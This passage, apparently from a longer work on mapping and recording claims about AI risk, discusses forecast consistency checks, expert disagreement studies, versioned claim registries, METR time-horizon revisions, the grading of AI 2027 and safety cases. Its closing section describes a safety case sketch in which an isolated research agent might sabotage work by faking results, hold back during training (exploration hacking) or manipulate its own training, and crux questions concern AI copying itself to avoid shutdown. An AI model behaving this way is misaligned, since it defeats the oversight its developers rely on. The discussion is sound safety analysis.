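Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by treating the model's answers as prices from Hanson's market maker and calculating the largest profit a trader could guarantee. A model that gives an event 0.5 and its opposite 0.6 scores about 0.01, which they use as the threshold for failure. By their formula, answers of 0.89 and 0.01 score nearly 0.06, although both pairs miss the correct total of 1 by 0.1. Errors near 0 and 1 count for more, which seems right for AI risk, where one person's answer may be 0.1% and another's 1%.

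OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check in 58% of cases on questions from forecasting sites and in 52% on questions from news articles. It failed expected evidence in 47% and 45%. Every model in the study is long out of date, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The relation between consistency and accuracy is of more lasting interest. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent models also made worse forecasts:

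| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A different, statistical measure of inconsistency had combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66 with forecasting errors. But Paleka and colleagues tested few models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with forecasting errors, at 0.55 and 0.38. Inconsistency correlated a little more strongly, but the results varied a lot between checks.

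They also tried to improve forecasts by making them consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini two related questions, then replaced its answers with the consistent ones that would earn a trader the most by betting against the originals. If the model gave a probability of 0.5 to a question and 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, the program changed both to about 0.55. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but it didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

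This isn't surprising, because a forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. It fails the conditional check, because the probability of A times the probability of B given A is 0.25, not the 0.5 given for A and B together. This may partly explain why conditional questions predicted accuracy better.

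A registry should therefore point out inconsistent numbers and ask the person who gave them which one to change. If software adjusted Maya's four numbers until they were consistent, it might change three sound estimates to fit one careless one.

### Asking people what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, has tried asking experts and forecasters to supply the questions for a tree. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe interviews with 21 experts, mostly on AI risk, and three superforecasters. A typical interview lasted an hour and went like this:

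1. The interviewee estimates the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which the researchers define as a population below 5,000.
2. The interviewee suggests events that could happen by about 2030 and would change this estimate significantly. Each should have at least a 10% chance of happening.
3. The interviewee chooses one, supposes that it has happened, and gives a new estimate for extinction.
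4. They repeat the exercise for later dates, often 2050 and 2070, supposing each time that the earlier events have happened.

Afterwards, the researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with rules for resolving them.

A good question has to be one whose answer is uncertain and would make a difference. The institute's score for this, the value of information, can be calculated from a standard measure of uncertainty, which is zero at probabilities of 0 and 1 and highest at 0.5:

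H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

If U is the final outcome and C is the event in the question, the value of C is the expected fall in uncertainty about U:

H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U given C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))]

Dividing this by H(P(U)) gives the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a companion study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives an example. Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The answer is therefore expected to remove about 2.1% of her uncertainty, which is high by the standards of these studies. If another event would raise her estimate to 90% but had only a 0.1% chance of happening, asking about it would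 be expected to remove only about 0.2%, because she can be almost sure that the answer will be no.

Eight superforecasters gave quick answers to all 75 questions, and the researchers chose 13 for a longer survey. The survey software checked whether each person's probabilities were consistent. Suppose someone put the chance of extinction at 1%, the chance of an event at 20%, and the chance of extinction if that event happened at 10%. The last two numbers imply at least a 2% chance of extinction, so the software would prompt them to correct their answers.

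McCaslin and colleagues then compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative. The top question from the interviews asked about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response. Learning its answer was expected to reduce the superforecasters' uncertainty by 6.3% on average, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

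The comparison is somewhat biased towards the interviews, because the same eight superforecasters had helped to filter the interview questions, while the researchers had picked the others mainly for their popularity. It shows that people who look for informative questions find better ones than people who don't, but not how much the tree contributed. With so few participants, one strong opinion could also raise a question's average, and every question had at least one respondent who learned little or nothing from it. The filtering was unreliable too. The experts' second-favourite question for 2030 was one the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half.

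The method takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Probabilities for combinations of events take even more work. Ten questions were posted for public forecasting on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) page in August 2024, so other people can at least use the results.

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests an easier way to compare two people's reasoning, in which one borrows the other's breakdown of the problem and fills in new probabilities. The borrower may find a question worth adding to their own model, or learn that the two of them disagree only about its probability.

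### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their views. The organisers chose two groups of eleven because they disagreed with each other. One group were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. The other group were "concerned" about AI, and the organisers found them through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the effective altruism community.

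The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. They argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The organisers asked for ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and longer forecasts on four, all drawn from about 250 ideas for cruxes.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimates hardly converged:

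| Group | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI, so news accounted for much of even this small change.

Rosenberg and colleagues don't think misunderstanding explains much of the gap, because each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other group did. But someone might be able to repeat an argument without seeing why others find it convincing. The definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either. When asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups gave median probabilities of 1% and 32%.

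#### The strongest crux

The question that did most to narrow the gap was about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, then called ARC Evals. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael:

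| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would push them further apart, so the expected narrowing comes entirely from a no, which would reassure Yael. To combine the two cases, Rosenberg and colleagues use a compromise probability of about 22% for a yes. With the numbers in the table, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Their own figure for the narrowing is slightly larger, at 1.2 points, or about 5% of the gap.

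Even this small improvement depends on whose probability of a yes is right. A coherent person can't expect new evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction on average, because they would already have moved it. The expected gap after the answer is still 22.7 points using Yael's 31.5%, and about 20.9 using Blake's 15%. So Blake expects the gap to narrow because Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does, and Yael has no reason to expect any narrowing.

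Coherence also limits the sceptics. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if the METR question resolved yes, but gave that only a 1% chance of happening.

#### What the other questions revealed

Apart from one question about economic growth that runs to 2070, each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe. A yes to the concerned group's question would have lowered their median estimate to 6% and left the median sceptic's unchanged. These questions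 are little use on an argument map because they don't show why people would change their minds. They may still be sensible choices, since trusted colleagues would presumably have a reason for changing theirs.

Otherwise, the concerned group most valued questions about war between major powers, solutions to the alignment problem and dangerous abilities. The sceptics put more value on questions about new lethal technologies and about AI actually seeking power or swaying an election. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before deployment.

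Some questions failed because of their wording. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems would seek power and resources as a means to other goals, but a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this was worthless. One participant thought it wouldn't be difficult to demonstrate, and another said the result depended entirely on who judged the demonstrations.

The conditional questions were also ambiguous. If the US passed strict AI rules, the rules might reduce the danger, but their passage might also be a sign that AI had become alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants took such signs into account. An arrow based on their answers would therefore show what a new law would be evidence of, so policymakers shouldn't use it to estimate what the law would achieve.

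Like the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's premises, the group medians here aren't always consistent with each other. On the ten-minute version of the METR question, the concerned group's median estimate for catastrophe was 25% at the start, 20% if the answer was yes, and 12% if it was no. One person couldn't consistently give all three estimates, because the overall probability has to lie between the two conditional ones. A registry that checks forecasts for coherence should check each person's before taking medians.

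#### Disagreements that 2030 can't settle

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in most economically relevant work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that at least one of several terrible outcomes would happen in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

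They also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. A map could include both starting points as claims, but no single observation before 2030 would refute either.

The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap all the evidence up to 2030 could close.

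Participants made these forecasts weeks after the release of GPT-4, and expectations from that period have quickly become outdated. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Most of the crux questions run until 2030. They can resolve yes early, but the METR question can't resolve no before the end of that year, and the expected convergence came from a no.

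### Ideas that people haven't met

The participants in the collaboration had studied each other's arguments, but most AI researchers haven't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the other saw AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The groups overlapped more than this suggests. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks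 and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and a person can consistently hold both views.

Many respondents didn't know the concepts used in arguments about AI risk. These are the shares who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it:

| Concept | Share |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that are hard for people to check) | 58% |
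| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what people would want if they knew more and thought better) | 77% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the table implies that at least 37% knew a little about it. Either way, most respondents knew almost nothing about one of the main premises in the debate.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with these ideas. Field suggests that explaining AI safety should begin with the concepts. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the survey can't show whether familiarity leads to concern or concern leads to familiarity. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Unfamiliarity also can't fully explain low concern, because the sceptics in the collaboration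 spent weeks on these arguments and hardly changed their views.

People can give the same probability for different reasons, and this affects how a registry should treat disagreement. Suppose two researchers both give 5% to the claim that advanced AI will resist being switched off. One has considered instrumental convergence and thinks the argument fails for systems trained on human feedback. The other has never come across the idea. New evidence about training could change the first researcher's mind, while a short explanation of the argument might change the second's. A registry could tell these cases apart by asking people, before they record their probabilities, which supporting arguments they have considered.

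## Recording claims over time: versions, sources and resolution

Ana gave a probability of 0.8 to C1, the claim about AI systems that can act alone for weeks. In two years, that number will be hard to interpret unless the registry also records when she gave it, which wording she was judging and what evidence she had.

### A claim with a history

The invented record below has the fields an entry needs and shows claim C1 as Ana first entered it and after two revisions. Her evidence is the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI systems can complete. Claim T, also in the registry, is that this trend will continue.

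| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | C1 | C1 | C1 |
| Wording | Developers will build AI systems able to act alone for weeks by 2035 | Same | By 31 December 2035, a developer will have built an AI system able to act alone for at least 14 days |
| Author | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Source | METR's trend, first task suite | METR's trend, second task suite | Same |
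| Credence and date | 0.75, 1 December 2025 | 0.80, 2 February 2026 | 0.80, 1 June 2026 |
| Dependencies | Rests on T; K rests on C1 | Same | Same |
| Review date | 1 June 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Resolution criterion | None | None | True if an independent tester reports a system that finished a 14-day task without human help; false if nobody has by the deadline |
| Outcome | Open | Open | Open |
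| Reason for change | First entry | Evidence corrected | Wording changed |

The first revision raises C1 by 0.05. Readers who follow the link to K can see that Ana's result for the whole chain must also rise, from 0.15 to 0.16.

The second revision settles what C1 means. "By 2035" could refer to the beginning or the end of the year, "weeks" could mean two or ten, and version 1 didn't specify what would count as proof. Tom gave his 0.6 for the old wording, so the registry should mark that number as unconfirmed until he has read the new wording.

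If Ana had resolved C1 by requiring an 80-hour time horizon on METR's measure, she would have settled a different claim. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which METR expects the system to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current measurements, warns that this is not the length of time a system can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

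### Why a claim changed

Claims change for four main reasons, and each calls for different follow-up:

- Something happened in the world, such as the release of a more capable model. Dependent claims need review, but the old credence may have been reasonable at the time.
- Somebody corrected the evidence. Every claim that cites it needs review, including claims about the past, even though nothing new has happened.
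- The wording changed, so old credences and objections may no longer apply.
- The author changed her mind about the same evidence. Other people have no reason to follow unless her reasoning persuades them.

A single revision often mixes these kinds of change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That date marks the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The update switched to METR's new task suite, which was a correction of evidence, and added results for new models, which were news about the world. Kokotajlo had also changed his mind, though in response to a new model. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from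 three years to one.

Their fourth reason was a shorter estimate of how long time horizons take to double. It combines the others, since it came from the new suite, the new models and further analysis of the existing data. Someone who trusts METR's measurements but isn't impressed by Opus 4.6 should accept only part of the move to 2028, so a registry would ideally record how far each reason moved the date.

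People can also disagree about which reason applies. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Previously, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. They changed their forecasts in response to a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change, but thought that many such updates were "people fixing their failure to update previously", since AI companies had already been describing their internal pace. Dated sources would help test this by showing how long evidence was available before anyone changed their forecast.

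### New numbers for old models

METR changed its published values for existing models twice in five weeks, although the models themselves were the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, moved from 170 tasks to 228 and also changed the software that runs the tests. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, often because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The 50% time horizons moved in both directions:

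| Model | Old value (minutes) | New value (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Progress looked faster because the estimates for older models had moved down and those for newer models had moved up. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and accepts that this slightly changes the quantity it is estimating. The update was therefore partly a change of wording, because "GPT-5's time horizon" now refers to a slightly different quantity.

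METR re-evaluated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed too much adaptation, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. Its long-run trend therefore combines old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with newer values for later models. If a registry stored a time horizon without naming the task suite, readers couldn't tell whether the value was old or new.

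The second change, on 3 March 2026, corrected a mistake in the statistics. METR estimates a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives 0.5 when t equals h, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting program had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Strong models succeed at most of the tasks, so a curve that is too shallow overestimates h, the task length at which their success falls to 50%. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less.

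METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction. When METR left out publicly available tasks, its figure for Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. The task lengths are also noisy, with 80% of individual human attempts falling within about three times the true length. A registry should therefore store the range and the method along with the number.

METR keeps a dated list of updates on its measurements page and still offers the results from the first suite. But the one-line entry for 3 March reports the correction without giving its size. An answer to a common question on the same page still gives GPT-5's time horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is close to its value on the old suite. Somebody probably typed the number into the text by hand, so later updates to the data didn't change it. A registry can avoid this by having the text draw each number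 from the claim's registry entry.

### Formats that already exist

Scientists and fact-checkers already publish claims in formats that software can read, and forecasting sites keep dated records of predictions. None of these formats has every field in C1's record.

A nanopublication is a scientific publication containing a single assertion, such as a link between a gene and a disease, along with the assertion's provenance and a record of who published it and when. Its identifier usually includes a code calculated from the contents, so any change to the contents makes the identifier wrong. To correct a nanopublication, its author publishes a new one that names the old one as superseded. This preserves the history, but a program that doesn't look for newer versions will continue to use the old one.

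ClaimReview is a set of tags that fact-checkers add to their web pages so that search engines can find the claim, the person who made it and the verdict. The tags record a judgment made on one occasion and have no standard way to show which other claims depend on it. They also depend on outside companies to use them. Google announced in June 2025 that it would stop showing ClaimReview summaries in search results, which probably weakened fact-checkers' incentive to keep adding the tags.

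| | Nanopublication | ClaimReview | Question on a forecasting site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A scientific assertion | Something a person or organisation said | A future event |
| Provenance | A required part | Speaker, source and fact-checker | Usually background links |
| Credence | Not required | A verdict on a rating scale | Probabilities with dates |
| Record of changes | New version names the old one | Depends on the publisher | History of forecasts |
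| Outcome | None | The verdict | Set by the resolution criterion |

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus come closest to what C1 needs, because they fix the resolution criterion in advance and show how the forecast changed. But they usually don't record the argument behind the forecast, so a graph may show that a probability dropped in March without showing which premise people had stopped believing.

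### Scoring a forecast that has resolved

Once a claim has an outcome, the registry can give each person's credence a Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. *2025 in AI predictions*, a hand-made collection of forecasts with verdicts, includes Aidan McLau's forecast, with probability 0.6, that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics) in 2025. None did, so his score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. A forecast of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and a forecast of 0.1 would have scored 0.01.

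Ana gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes C1 is 80% likely and reports 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging down to 60% gives her a worse expected score of 0.20.

A registry also needs a rule for which version of a forecast to score. If only the last one counted, Ana could raise her credence in C1 to 0.99 the day before it resolved as true and get an almost perfect score. Averaging her score over every day she held a credence prevents this. The averaging requires exact dates, which is another reason not to overwrite old entries.

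Loosely worded predictions are hard to score. The same collection quotes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" and calls it mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The forecaster first decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but on a closer look found the result more ambiguous.

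### The AI 2027 authors grade themselves

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Readers took the title as a firm date, so in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The note is dated and appears beside the original text, so readers can tell the clarification from the forecast.

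AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. It graded 15 quantitative predictions, including ones about computing power, a coding benchmark, time horizons, company revenue and valuation, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It estimated a pace for each, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65.

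They then used the pace to adjust the scenario's dates. Its final stretch, from automated coding to superintelligence, runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the range moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, while averaging by category gives 0.58 to 0.66. The authors preferred to average by category because they considered computing power less central than the other subjects. This made their record look worse, so the choice doesn't seem self-serving, but an averaging rule fixed in 2025 would have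 removed the need to choose.

Some of the individual grades also raise problems of record-keeping:

- Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace according to a central path from the authors' 2025 model. A graph they had originally shared contained an error, and against that graph the pace was only 0.66. The grade therefore depends on which version counts as the prediction.
- The speed-up of AI research was well behind. This was mainly because the authors now thought that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed when they wrote the scenario. Kokotajlo replied to a reader that this "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh, since there had been real progress during the year from a lower starting point.
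- The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project post noted that OpenAI had since found the benchmark contaminated and some of its tests flawed.

The 1.04 figure reflects METR's January update but predates the March correction by three weeks. A dependency graph would have marked the figure for recalculation.

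Other predictions were hard to grade. The authors thought it most likely that no company had carried out a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, but they were very uncertain because companies disclose so little. In the scenario, AI systems in ordinary use no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoke them. "MechaHitler", a 2025 incident involving xAI's chatbot Grok, was a possible counterexample, but users' prompts had contributed to it.

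The authors found most of their qualitative predictions on pace, with comments such as "this seems broadly accurate". They acknowledged that one passage, on how companies train AI models, was already true when they published it. They also wrote that the top US companies were closer together than predicted, with a lead of perhaps zero to two months. A reader asked which company was supposed to be in the lead, because without a name nobody could check the grade.

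By the summer, the estimate had risen: *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, with 75% as a working figure. But the group had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so part of the rise may come from the change in the list. They left one prediction, about the computing budget of China's largest AI company, ungraded for lack of data. Their biggest miss was on public attention to AI, and they wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than the survey suggested. They may well be right, but they would have had less reason to question the measure if it had favoured their prediction.

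The State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades its own forecasts, never edits their original wording and gives a reason for every verdict. Of its ten forecasts from 2025, it counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its success rate is therefore 20%, or 70% if partial hits count. The report advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. A simple improvement would be for both sides of a dispute to agree on an outside judge before the forecast begins.

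### Forethought's designs

Keeping such records by hand takes a lot of work, and the research organisation Forethought has proposed that AI could do much of it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes two tools that resemble parts of a claim registry.

The first, provenance tracing, would let a reader click on any claim and see where it came from. Software would break documents into single claims, follow their citations and estimate links that authors left implicit. It would then score each claim by the quality of its sources, checking for circular citations and conflicts of interest. A public database would keep the versions and let people endorse or object to individual links.

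The second, reliability tracking, would collect a public figure's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would check each one against sources or later events, and the tool would combine the results into a rating for each type of statement. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

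Forethought considers both tools roughly feasible and mentions early prototypes of reliability tracking, but it reports no test of either tool. An overview of the series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), calls the proposals "just early sketches". The proposals are useful as lists of parts and known problems, but they give no evidence that the parts would work together.

Forethought notes that errors can build up when a language model works on its own earlier output. If a model followed each link correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get a chain of ten links right only about 60% of the time. Provenance tracing may also be useful only at large scale, which makes it hard to learn from a small version. Another difficulty is that a claim can cite a good source that later changes. METR corrected some of the numbers in its January table in March,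 so the software would have to track versions of the source as well as the citation.

Vague claims make reliability especially hard to track. Forethought's best guess is to score them by a weighted average over their plausible interpretations. If Musk's prediction were true on one reading and false on another, it might then score about half. A pundit could always avoid a bad rating by being vague enough, unless the tool also penalised vagueness. Forethought does anticipate other ways of gaming the score, such as making only boring claims or deleting old ones, and suggests tracking both.

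### The claims that resolve first

A person's record covers only the claims that have resolved, which are often not the most important ones. Of the three premises behind K, C1 is the easiest to settle, because someone can watch a system work for 14 days. C2, about unintended goals, is much harder to observe, but it was the crux between Ana and Tom. Ana could have an excellent Brier score on a hundred claims like C1 and still be badly wrong about C2.

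The AI 2027 grades have the same bias. Nearly half of the quantitative predictions concerned computing power, but the AI Futures Project writes that most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that the claims about alignment were not graded in this way. Those claims are harder to check, because a passed alignment test is much weaker evidence than a revenue figure. The commenter's explanation, that nobody can check whether a model was aligned until something goes wrong, is too strong, since tests can catch some misaligned behaviour earlier.

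Even accurate forecasts on relevant claims may not settle a disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* observes that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still differ about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about what benchmarks measure. It cites this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and the company Mechanize. If both predicted the scores correctly, the results would give neither a reason to concede.

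Another commenter on the AI 2027 grading quoted a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's older "bio anchors" model, which estimated when AI would become transformative. The model came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, while the retrospective puts the real figure at 200% and identifies this as the forecast's largest source of error. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input. A grade based on how many inputs she got right would have been misleadingly good.

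The speed-up of AI research may be the equivalent input for AI 2027, since it strongly affects when the scenario's later events would happen and is very hard to measure. In February 2026 it was one of the predictions furthest behind schedule. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's new estimate that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. The estimate covered only Anthropic, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the company's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

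A registry could make this bias visible by showing, beside a person's score, which premises of the main conclusion have resolved (for K, none have).

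## Safety cases and nuclear risk models: arguments that must be kept current

Ana faces no consequences if she leaves C1 unrevised for ten years. The stakes are higher for safety cases, a kind of argument map that engineers write for aircraft, oil platforms and nuclear plants, because an operator may need one to get permission to run the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British law has required them for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

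Tying the map to a decision limits its size. The writer of a safety case can omit anything that doesn't bear on whether a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, whereas Wigmore had no rule for what to leave out of a chart. The decision also gives people a reason to revise the map, since permission to run one version of a system may not cover the next. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the premise that developers of the most capable general-purpose AI should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

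### Two notations

Tim Kelly developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) at the University of York in the 1990s. Its "goals" are claims, which the writer breaks down into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. "Strategies" explain how a claim breaks down, and "solutions" point to the evidence. Assumptions and context, such as where operators will use the system, go in separate boxes. A context box applies to the claim it is attached to and everything below that claim.

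Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which came from the British consultancy Adelard, has fewer parts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its "argument" as a rule that links evidence or smaller claims to the claim they support. When the smaller claims don't logically guarantee the larger one, the writer adds a side-claim explaining why they are enough. In the running example, the warrant W, which links C1, C2 and C3 to K, would be a side-claim.

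### One branch of an AI safety case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has sketched what safety cases for AI might look like. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine a company that does AI research with an agent slightly more capable than people. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it runs for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The danger is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

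To prevent this, the company trains the agent through debate. One copy breaks its answer into subclaims and another gives each subclaim a probability, so between them they produce something close to an argument map with credences. A program that imitates human judges decides who wins, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that honesty becomes the winning strategy. The case for safety then rests on four key claims:

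1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well makes few mistakes.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because the company continues the training.
4. With so few errors, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Key claim 1 breaks down further. Good play has to be possible with realistic computing power, training has to have settled into a stable state, and that state has to be one of good play. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the stable state is one of good play, which takes three more claims:

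| Claim | Evidence | Recorded defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Training can reach good play in a realistic time | A mathematical result about a simpler kind of game | D5.1: some knowledge may take enormous arguments to spell out |
| The main way to miss it is for the agent to hold back | None | D5.2: the agent manipulates its own training; D5.3: training gets stuck in a worse state |
| The agent isn't holding back | Tests showing that it has tried the strategies that pay, which nobody yet knows how to build reliably | None in the text, but the missing tests are a major gap |

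"Holding back" here means exploration hacking, in which the agent avoids high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A defeater is a claim that, if true, would undermine part of the argument. Buhl and colleagues answer D5.2 by assuming that the agent isn't extremely superhuman. They have no good evidence against D5.3. Their view that holding back is the main problem is "mostly a hunch", so they left its evidence box blank.

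Dung's procedure would accept D5.3, because nothing attacks it, and so would reject the claim above it. That would be too harsh, since nobody has asserted that training does get stuck. An unanswered defeater leaves the argument incomplete. Buhl and colleagues conclude something similar about the whole sketch, which they say is "not strong with current techniques". They still think writing it was useful, because it showed them which research was missing.

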